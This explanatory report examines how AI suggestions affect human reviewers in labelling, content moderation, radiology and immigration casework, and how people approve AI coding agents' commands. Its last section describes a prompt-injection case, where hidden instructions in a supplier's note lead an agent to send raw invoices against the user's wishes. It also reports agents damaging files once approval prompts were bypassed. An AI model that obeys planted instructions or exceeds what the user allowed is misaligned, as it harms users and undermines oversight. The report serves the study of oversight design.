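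A reviewer who reads a list of suggestions can reject a bad one at a glance, but has to go back to the source to notice a missing one. Fort and colleagues had earlier found that people marking names in text overlooked names that the software had not already marked. Software can also help with omissions if people do their own search first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling characteristics of speakers in several languages, the model found some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

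### When suggestions improve the labels

In the three-person example, where each reviewer copies the machine half the time, a machine that is right 95% of the time raises each person's accuracy from 80% to about 88% and the majority's from 90% to 94%. Copying improves a single reviewer's accuracy whenever the machine is more accurate than they are. It improves the majority's accuracy only if the machine is right more than about 88% of the time, because the gain must also offset the loss of independent judgments. A machine that is right 85% of the time would therefore make each reviewer more accurate but the final labels less accurate.

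Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, studied a task with much clearer answers, labelling each word in English sentences as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Two annotators labelled 50 sentences by hand. They later relabelled them, starting from the output of a good automatic tagger for half and a poor one for the rest.

| | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy with suggestions |
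|---|---|---|
| Better annotator, good tagger (96.4% accurate) | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Better annotator, poor tagger (81.6% accurate) | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker annotator, good tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker annotator, poor tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Suggestions from the good tagger halved the weaker annotator's errors and barely changed the better annotator's. Suggestions from the poor tagger more than doubled the better annotator's errors, from 1.9% to 4.2% of words. Many of these errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated more without suggestions, but they also felt they were more likely to overlook things when working by hand.

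The good tagger also changed the kind of mistakes people made. The better annotator made fewer random errors but copied the tagger's tendency to label past participles as adjectives. Agreement between the two annotators rose from 0.947 to 0.983 on a scale similar to kappa, even though only one of them became more accurate. These figures are rough because they come from two people labelling 50 sentences, on a second pass over familiar text. They still fit the example well, because the suggestions replaced scattered mistakes with shared ones.

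The two annotators took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to annotate ten sentences by hand, and about 2.5 minutes each with the good tagger. In a separate test, a tagger that Fort and Sagot had trained on only 50 sentences, with 81.6% accuracy, saved nearly as much time as the best one. A project manager therefore can't tell from the annotators' speed whether the suggestions are good.

Suggestions seem to have helped untrained people too in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Social science students decided whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions and labelled 71% of the test tweets correctly. Seven others saw suggestions from a fixed model and labelled 91% correctly. In a third group, whose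 model kept learning from each student's answers, accuracy was 83%.

The suggestions were more accurate in this test than they would have been on new tweets, because the test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. The fixed model's suggestions matched the experts' answers 97% of the time, but the model was right only 68% of the time on tweets held back from its training. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading would have scored 97%, compared with the 91% that the students achieved. The result shows that very good suggestions raise accuracy, but it can't show how well the students would have caught bad ones.

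Beck, Lee and colleagues also checked whether the students became less critical over time. Their acceptance rate barely changed, going from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in the other. The students corrected many of the model's mistakes, including 99 cases in which it had labelled an unrelated tweet as a comment on government measures, such as one about the fashion model Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip. These corrections are good evidence that the students were reading the tweets. But an acceptance rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether they accepted the right suggestions.

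Training may protect people from wrong suggestions when the task has clear answers. Fort and Sagot cite research on Hindi and Bangla in which untrained annotators followed a tagger's suggestions more than trained ones did. Expertise helped the policy analysts much less. They had to choose between overlapping topics and had nothing like a grammar book to check against, and even a trained reviewer needs such a reference to reject a wrong suggestion with confidence.

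Researchers sometimes show suggestions mainly to save time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people judged the emotions in short texts, first with a language model's labels visible and then without. Working without the labels took about 50% longer and slightly lowered agreement, so the team kept them visible for the remaining 160 texts. This is sensible if the final labels only need to be plausible, but it is a poor basis for testing the same model, because the time and agreement figures don't show whether people had stopped noticing its mistakes.

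### What is lost when people stop disagreeing

Some disagreement between labelers comes from carelessness, and removing it improves the data. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, points out that people also disagree because an item is difficult or subjective, or because more than one answer is plausible. Plank argues that this variation is informative and affects every stage of building a model, from training data to the final test.

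Suppose five people read a sarcastic post, and three call it hateful while two do not. A dataset can record just the majority's answer or keep the 3–2 split, which researchers call a soft label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing body of research that uses such splits to train models. But if a suggested label turns the 3–2 vote into 5–0, the recorded votes no longer show the disagreement. A model trained on them learns to treat a borderline post as a clear case, and a model tested on them is marked wrong for an answer that two of the five people would have given on their own.

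Ignoring human inconsistency can make a model look much better than it is. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis by Gordon and colleagues of a well-known test for detecting toxic comments. A model had scored 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 after Gordon and colleagues allowed for people giving different answers to the same comment on different occasions.

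The choice of model can also decide disputed cases without anyone noticing. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models that labelled items from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. Any two of the models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the items. If a company showed one model's labels to its reviewers and they mostly accepted them, how that model applied the safety rules would decide many of those cases. Reviewers shown a different model's labels might agree with each other just as often but settle on different labels.

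Suggested answers may also make people less willing to admit that they are unsure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six questions and could decline any of them. Those who could consult an AI were less willing to decline, even when its advice was wrong. An "unsure" button on a review form could likewise lose much of its value, because a wrong suggestion gives a doubtful reviewer an answer to submit.

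The simplest protection is to collect the reviewer's answer before showing the machine's. *WhoSaidIt* did this for more than 10,000 items, then had an expert settle the disagreements. This gives up much of the time that suggestions might save. A faster compromise is to use suggestions for most of the training data and have people label the test data alone. Using a different model for the suggestions would be a weaker safeguard, since GPT-4's and Llama's answers were closer to each other than to those of people who had worked without help.

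Even an empty form does not guarantee independent answers. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites a study in which 33 to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. If five workers paste the same quote into the same chatbot, its output will anchor all five answers, and the project's organisers will not see it.

### Blurred images as the default view

Some content moderation tools blur images by default until the moderator chooses to see more, because repeated exposure to violence and abuse can cause lasting psychological harm. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) proposed an experiment on this idea in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, and Das, Dang and Lease (2020) ran a later version, reported in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*. Online workers used one of six interface designs to sort images into sexual, graphic, safe or other content, then said whether they would feel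 emotionally drained by such work.

| Design | How the worker sees more | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | – | 40% |
| Medium blur | Not possible | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong blur | Not possible | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | Adjusts the blur of the whole image | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur with click | Permanently clears a small area with each click | −1.6 | 51% |
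| Strong blur with hover | Clears a small area while the pointer is over it | +0.4 | 18% |

Workers were much less accurate when they could not remove the blur. With the three adjustable designs, neither accuracy nor time taken differed significantly from the results with no blur. The hover design did best overall. Workers who used it scored significantly lower for emotional exhaustion than those who saw the images unblurred. Clicking to clear each area seems to have been tiring in itself.

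The evidence on distress is weaker than it appears in the table. Each worker judged only nine images, then imagined doing the job all day. Judging from the percentages, only 30 to 40 people answered for each design. Das and colleagues found no significant differences in comfort or in the overall balance of positive and negative feelings, although people with the slider reported more positive emotions than those with no blur.

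Professional moderators have also reacted less favourably to blurring. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tested grey and blurred images in a live review system at Google. The grey images improved moderators' mood, but the blurred ones caused difficulties. Das and colleagues report that blurring irritated the moderators, even though they could see the original by pointing at the image. Someone with hundreds of images to clear may have to uncover nearly all of them, which adds work without much reducing what they see. A grey image hides less, but the moderator can often judge it without a further step. For video, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* found that turning footage into a cartoon, or mixing in pleasant videos, significantly reduced negative emotions.

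Park and colleagues applied the same idea to text. Their tool covered the name of the group under attack and replaced abusive expressions with milder ones, and the full version let moderators click to see the original words. In a trial with 80 people, accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% with or without the changes, and people who saw the milder wording caught slightly more hate speech. The milder wording did not make them feel measurably better or less tired, although in interviews they described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare. They also rated the comments as less severe, which could matter on a platform where severity decides whether the writer gets a warning or a ban.

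None of these experiments shows what blurring does in a queue where nearly every image is harmless. Two thirds of the images Das and colleagues used were sexual or graphic, so workers had good reason to look closely. A moderator who expects the next image to be fine might approve it without uncovering it. The software could at least record whether the moderator uncovered any part of each image, and a manager could then send those approved without being uncovered to someone else.

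## Making it easier or harder to disagree with the machine

Uncovering a blurred image adds a step before the moderator decides. Some review forms add a step after the decision, but only if the reviewer rejects the machine's answer. Rejecting means typing the correct value, writing a reason or leaving a record of having overridden the machine, while approving finishes the item.

Under the keystroke-level model, approving with a hotkey takes roughly 0.2 seconds, while rejecting and typing a five-digit correction takes about 2.6 seconds, plus the time to find the right figure. Rejecting with a written reason of 80 characters takes about 17.6 seconds, nearly as long as the 19 seconds that the Indian moderators had for a whole item. A record of who made each decision takes no keystrokes, but it can still discourage reviewers from disagreeing, because later readers can see who overruled a machine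 that was right.

Survey researchers have long known that some respondents learn to answer "no" when "yes" leads to follow-up questions and "no" doesn't. Beck and colleagues expected the same from people who check AI output and tested this in an experiment with emissions figures.

### Having to supply the right figure

The "AI" figures in that experiment came from the researchers, who wrote them by hand to control which ones were wrong. Experts had already established the correct values. The researchers varied three things and assigned workers at random to the eight possible combinations:

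- Workers who rejected a figure either had to enter the right one or did not.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their pay of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them came with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. The paper's abstract stresses the missed errors and says the requirement "reduced human engagement". Yet overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy did not differ in regressions that also accounted for the workers' backgrounds, their attitudes to AI and the time they spent.

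This looks like a higher threshold for flagging. The results for each type of error suggest that workers caught roughly two thirds of the wrong figures and rejected about a third of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of 0. If the requirement raised c by 0.1 without changing d′, the catch rate would fall from 67% to 63% and the false-alarm rate from 33% to 29%, so accuracy on the seven tables would barely change.

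A change in threshold can't easily explain the two-point rise in the simple comparison. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy could have risen that much only if the false-alarm rate fell by more points than the catch rate did. The rise may be due to chance or to small differences between the groups. Having to enter a correction could also have made people more accurate, because a worker who suspected an error had to go back to the table for the right number, and may have found that the AI's number was right.

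In a queue of 1,000 items with 20 flaws, the same small shift would mean about 35 fewer false alarms and, on average, 0.7 more missed flaws. The requirement would be worthwhile unless a missed flaw did nearly 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. A wrong label in a large training set probably wouldn't do that much harm, but a wrong dose of a drug easily could.

The effect might be larger in ordinary work. Workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, so typing a number added little to the task, but it would take up much of a five-second review. Each person also checked only ten tables, and Beck and colleagues suspect that the extra work would feel more burdensome later in a long session.

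### Attitudes, bonuses and difficult errors

Whether workers caught an error depended far more on its type than on whether they were required to correct it. They caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules on which emissions to count, although a summary of those rules appeared on every screen. One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

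A manager who sees a low catch rate should check which errors people are missing before redesigning the form, because making it easier to reject a figure doesn't help someone who can't tell that it breaks the rules.

Attitudes to AI also predicted how well people did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favourable attitudes rejected more of the AI's figures. They caught more errors and raised more false alarms, and were more accurate overall. The workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

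The sceptics' higher accuracy may depend on how many of the figures were wrong, so it may not be a good reason to recruit them. Four of the seven scored figures had errors, so a person who rejected more of them had a good chance of being right. If a worker with a catch rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 33% lowered c by 0.2, accuracy on these tables would rise by about one point. In a queue of 1,000 items where only 2% are flawed, the same change would lower accuracy from 67% to 60%. The worker would also catch one or two more of the 20 flawed items, which the organisation may want despite the lower accuracy.

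The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. Only one in ten people could win it, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, and a larger payment might have had more effect. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying their best and that the difficulty of the task limited their performance.

Starting with three wrong figures made no clear difference either. Workers may have already held firm beliefs about AI, or they may have judged each table separately. The result is weak evidence that a model's first few answers don't determine how carefully people check the rest. But nobody told the workers whether their first three decisions were right, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

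The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows how the conditions changed people's response to the AI's figures, but not whether they would have done better alone.

### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool that makes it more work for officials to reject a recommendation than to accept it. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other documents about it after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

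The training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay there. The Home Office has refused to say exactly which decisions the tool informs, arguing that migrants could use the information to manipulate the system.

In the Home Office's own description, the tool sounds more like a way to organise work. The ICO, the UK's information rights regulator, quotes that description in a November 2024 decision notice. According to the Home Office, the software applies rules that include or exclude certain conditions, then recommends the next immigration action for staff to consider. The stated aim is to give staff more time for casework by saving them from searching for the next case.

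A hasty acceptance can do more harm when it leads directly to action against someone than when an official examines the case first and could still notice a mistake. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that human involvement often appears limited, partly because of "design nudges" towards acceptance and partly because guidance for caseworkers is unclear and inconsistent.

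None of this shows how often officials accept recommendations or how many of the accepted ones are wrong. The emissions experiment gives some reason to expect fewer rejections when rejecting takes more work, and the targets and backlogs that Privacy International describes could strengthen the effect. But the officials are trained staff who make decisions about people's lives, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for them.

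Asking officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation can help developers find out where the rules fail. But those explanations can't show why officials accepted bad recommendations.

The unequal time limits are harder to justify. In the visual-search experiment with the Esc key, participants made nearly all their corrections after missing a target, which is like wrongly accepting a recommendation. If officials make similar slips, they need at least as long to reverse an acceptance as to reverse a rejection.

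### Disagreement that stays on file

Radiologists might hesitate to contradict an AI if its result stays in the patient's record, where a lawyer could later find it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this with six radiologists in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, but left one out of the analysis for doubting the cover story.

Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists also received results from what they believed was an AI program. The researchers had made up these results, which were wrong for 12 patients. Four patients with cancer were marked "normal", and eight without cancer were marked "abnormal".

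The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted after one session and kept after the other two. In one of those two, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's result was "abnormal". The table gives the error rates for the 12 patients with wrong AI results.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
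| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led the radiologists to make more errors. With no AI, they missed almost none of the four cancers. When the AI labelled the cancers normal and its result was kept on file, they missed a third. The increases in missed cancers and false alarms were statistically significant, except for the increase in false alarms in the session with boxes, which fell just short (p = 0.052).

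The evidence about keeping the AI's result instead of deleting it is weaker. Keeping it significantly increased false alarms (p = 0.03), but the increase in misses was not significant (p = 0.13). These percentages also come from very few decisions. Five radiologists each judged eight X-rays with a false "abnormal" result, or 40 readings per session, so the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% is about two readings.

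Adding boxes significantly reduced misses (p = 0.04) but not false alarms (p = 0.19). The reduction in misses is surprising because the missed cancers had no boxes on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice could also explain the improvement.

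The order of the sessions is less of a problem for the main result. The session without AI always came first, so practice should have improved the later sessions, yet the radiologists did worse in them on these 12 patients. They did better with AI on the patients for whom its result was right.

Keeping a record seems to work differently from requiring a correction. Requiring a correction made people less willing to reject anything, while keeping a record, if its effect is real, made radiologists less willing to contradict the AI, whether that meant calling for a scan or deciding against one. The record's effect could be larger in a hospital, because these radiologists knew that no patient would suffer and no court would see their answers.

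### Making the effort more equal

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each item is right and another correct the items that the first group flags. Reviewers in the first group then have no extra work to avoid by accepting an item. This could also keep the possible benefit of requiring corrections, since the person who looks for the right value may discover that the item was sound.

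Reviewer A from the earlier example, who catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound items, would pass on 114 of 1,000 items, of which only 16 have flaws. The second person would spend most of their time on false alarms. That is acceptable if each correction takes a minute, but perhaps not if it takes an hour.

The effort of writing reasons is harder to equalise. Requiring a reason for every approval would add more than seven hours to a queue of 1,500 items. Requiring one for a random 2% of approvals would add less than ten minutes and produce some explanations of mistaken approvals. But the effort would remain unequal, because reviewers would still rarely have to write a reason when they approve an item.

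The record of reviewers' decisions is the easiest part to change. If the software logs agreement with the machine as prominently as disagreement, approving a bad output is as visible as rejecting a good one. Whether reviewers then feel equally responsible for both mistakes depends on how their managers use the log.

### Seeing the suggestion together with the item

Even when agreeing and disagreeing with the machine take the same effort, a reviewer who sees its answer first may never form a separate opinion. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. They rated the images on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish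 the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But the drop in accuracy between the two columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and we can't separate the two without knowing how well the same radiologists rated these mammograms unaided. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have increased their trust, though the study didn't vary this, and early results made no difference in the emissions experiment.

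*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans, some of which came with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

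Both studies found that experience helps, but they differ on how much. The aneurysm study had only about three readers at each level, so its most experienced readers may have shown no change because of who those particular people were. The tasks also differ. A false mark points to a specific spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, while a suggested BI-RADS category rates the whole image without indicating what to check.

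Seeing another reader's findings first can also save time and help a person notice things they would have missed. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of reading chest CT scans in a British lung cancer screening trial. Four radiologists read some scans alone. With other scans, they first reviewed marks made by a radiographer, a specialist who takes the scans, and then searched for anything the radiographer had missed.

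With the marks, radiologists found an average of 91% of the lung nodules (small growths that might be cancer), compared with 78% without them. They took 7.2 minutes per scan instead of 9.1, but false detections rose from 33 to 60 per 100 scans. The improvement in finding nodules varied widely between radiologists. One went from 62% to 85%, while another stayed at about 90%.

Trained radiographers, not a machine, made the marks, and the radiologists still searched the whole scan themselves. The 7.2 minutes also exclude the radiographers' time. But in this trial, early suggestions helped radiologists find more nodules, though with more false detections. An organisation that hides suggestions until later may give up those extra findings.

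Here too, some responses took more effort than others. The radiologist accepted a mark by leaving it alone and rejected it by deleting it, but to change the type of nodule he had to fill in a new report and paste it into the record. A radiologist who agreed that there was a nodule but doubted its type therefore had a reason to let the radiographer's classification stand. The trial didn't measure whether this happened.

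### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Asking for a judgment first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they settle on an answer. Doctors use others, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three such functions with people who used AI advice.

Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that contained few. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simple designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, in one case with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs worked as follows:

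- Participants gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change it.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The accuracy figures below are for identifying the ingredient, the first part of the task.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
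| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people who had no AI did far better on those questions, so the designs removed less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions.

The forcing designs also did not raise accuracy overall. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people using these designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67% correct answers compared with 72% in the simple designs. The difference is too small to be sure of, but it would be expected if people became more willing to reject good advice as well as bad. That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

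The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment supports getting people to think before they accept an answer, but it doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting for the suggestion or asking for it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the puzzles about imaginary aliens, people who answered first were also less likely to follow poor advice, especially when they were timed.

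People can still defer to a model after recording their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and could revise their answers. When they changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

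The first kind of change is what a good review should produce, because the trainee looks at the image again and finds new evidence. A rise in confidence based on trust alone is more worrying. The answer stays the same, so the change doesn't affect the accuracy score, but a more confident doctor may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

People might give way to a more accurate machine even when they are right, because the machine is right in most of their disagreements. Suppose a reviewer chooses between two labels for 100 items and is right 80% of the time, while a machine is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they disagree on 23 items, with the machine right on 19 and the reviewer right on four.

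| What the reviewer does after a disagreement | Final accuracy | Machine errors caught (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 80% | 4 |
| Always accepts the machine's answer | 95% | 0 |
| Looks again and always decides correctly | 99% | 4 |

A reviewer who has learned that the machine is usually right when they disagree has good reason to accept its answer without looking again. Doing so raises the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 95%, but it makes the review pointless, because the machine is 95% accurate on its own. Judging first improves on the machine only if the reviewer then sees something besides the machine's answer, such as the source document or a marked area of the image, that helps them tell which answer is right.

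The software should keep the reviewer's first answer even if the reviewer changes it. Otherwise, the four items on which the reviewer was right at first would look the same as items on which the reviewer and the model agreed from the start. With both answers recorded, a manager can see how often reviewers switch and have someone check whether they switched to the right answer.

### The cost in time and goodwill

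Radiologists have resisted computer aids that require them to judge a scan before seeing the software's marks. Nair and colleagues suggest that this is because such aids require two rounds of reading. The radiologist interprets the whole scan, runs the software, then goes back to examine its marks. This may explain why hospitals had not widely adopted these aids for lung nodules at the time of the paper, although many studies had found that they helped people detect more nodules. Showing the marks at the start removes one round.

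Answering before seeing the machine's recommendation can add little time when the second step is short. In the alien puzzles, answering first added only three seconds per puzzle without timers but 14 seconds with them, because people who had the recommendation from the start sped up much more when timed. Answering first therefore seems to add the most time where people would otherwise work faster by copying the machine.

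Showing the suggestion only when it differs from the reviewer's answer would reduce the work. In the example with two labels, the reviewer would look again at 23 items out of 100. The reviewer would miss the one item that both got wrong, but seeing a matching suggestion would hardly have helped. This approach saves less work when the task has many possible answers, because reviewers and machines disagree more often.

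A fixed wait is simpler to build than a required first answer, but it wastes time. Thirty seconds on each of 1,000 items adds more than eight hours. The wait also gives reviewers time to think without giving them a reason to. If reviewers must instead answer before seeing the model's output, the organisation at least has something to compare with known answers. Under a quota, however, reviewers might click carelessly on a first answer because they expect to revise it.

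Users may dislike forcing designs, though the evidence is less clear than the abstract of Buçinca and colleagues' paper suggests. Participants rated these designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the AI, willingness to use the system often and sense of difficulty did not differ significantly between the two. The trade-off that the abstract describes comes mainly from correlations. People who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

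The benefits were also uneven. The researchers divided participants by their need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Among those who scored high, the forcing designs reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong answers from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant, although this group identified the right ingredient more often. The high scorers were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

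Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing designs only for the small share of decisions where they are likely to improve the result. That would limit the annoyance and delay, but it requires a way to predict which decisions those are. Using the AI's confidence to predict them is risky for the same reason that using it to set the time per item is.

Judging a case before seeing the machine's output is easiest when the reviewer can work from the same material as the machine, such as an image to diagnose or a quote to label. When the machine has written a long answer, the reviewer has to read it before approving or rejecting it. They could still open the source first and note the two or three facts that a correct answer must contain. This takes longer than choosing a label, but it lets them check the answer against those facts instead of relying only on how convincing it sounds.

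## Approval prompts for AI agents

A written answer stays the same while the reviewer checks it against a source, but a coding agent that asks to run a command usually stops until someone replies, and that person may be busy with other work. Approval also takes effect immediately, so pressing undo may be too late to reverse the command.

### What the reviewer sees and needs to know

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt from Claude Code's Manual mode, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (npm test) and four options. The reviewer can approve the command, approve it and stop prompts for similar commands, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse it. Three of the four options approve the command, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts.

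To judge a command, the reviewer needs to know what it will do, whether that fits the task they gave the agent, and whether they could undo it. They may not be able to tell any of this from the command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally removes files that the computer can rebuild. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. The reviewer would see the same command in both of the paper's sample projects, but in one it removes only the build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and the project's history.

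A command can also complete something harmful that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

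Hossain and colleagues tested whether a fuller prompt helps. Each of their 80 volunteers saw one of four designs and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table shows their results converted into the measures used for other reviews.

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
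| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

People with more information were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and also more inclined to refuse requests in general. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them may have helped further, but the 95% credible interval runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Half the requests were harmful. In ordinary work, where harmful requests are rarer, the low-prevalence effect would probably lower all four catch rates.

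### Ways out of the prompt

Users can avoid prompts with allow-rules, which let the agent run matching commands without asking. Choosing "don't ask again" creates such a rule. The bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all prompts, although Anthropic says rules that forbid particular commands still work in it.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python. A rule that lets the agent run any Python code is almost as broad as one that allows everything, because Python code can delete files or send them over the internet. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

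Even a narrow rule allows a command by name, and what that command does can change. For example, the project's own files determine what "npm test" runs, and the agent may be able to edit those files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Some reports fit both descriptions. These figures don't measure how risky it is to let agents act without asking, because nobody counted the sessions in which doing so caused no damage.

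Users mostly want to avoid being interrupted by approval prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one software practitioner said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. In the paper's survey of 107 practitioners, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true level of attention is probably lower.

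Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to stop developers from approving its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action this way. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code did so slightly less than the others (61% compared with 67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approval without close review was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

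Software could learn from a user's past answers and answer later prompts for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected decisions from 205 people about which personal data an imagined assistant could share. A model predicted further decisions with 85% accuracy. Such predictions are useful if the decisions reflect what people want, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Accuracy is also a misleading target, since a program that always predicted "yes" to Claude Code's prompts would be right 97% of the time.

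### Why people reject more plans than commands

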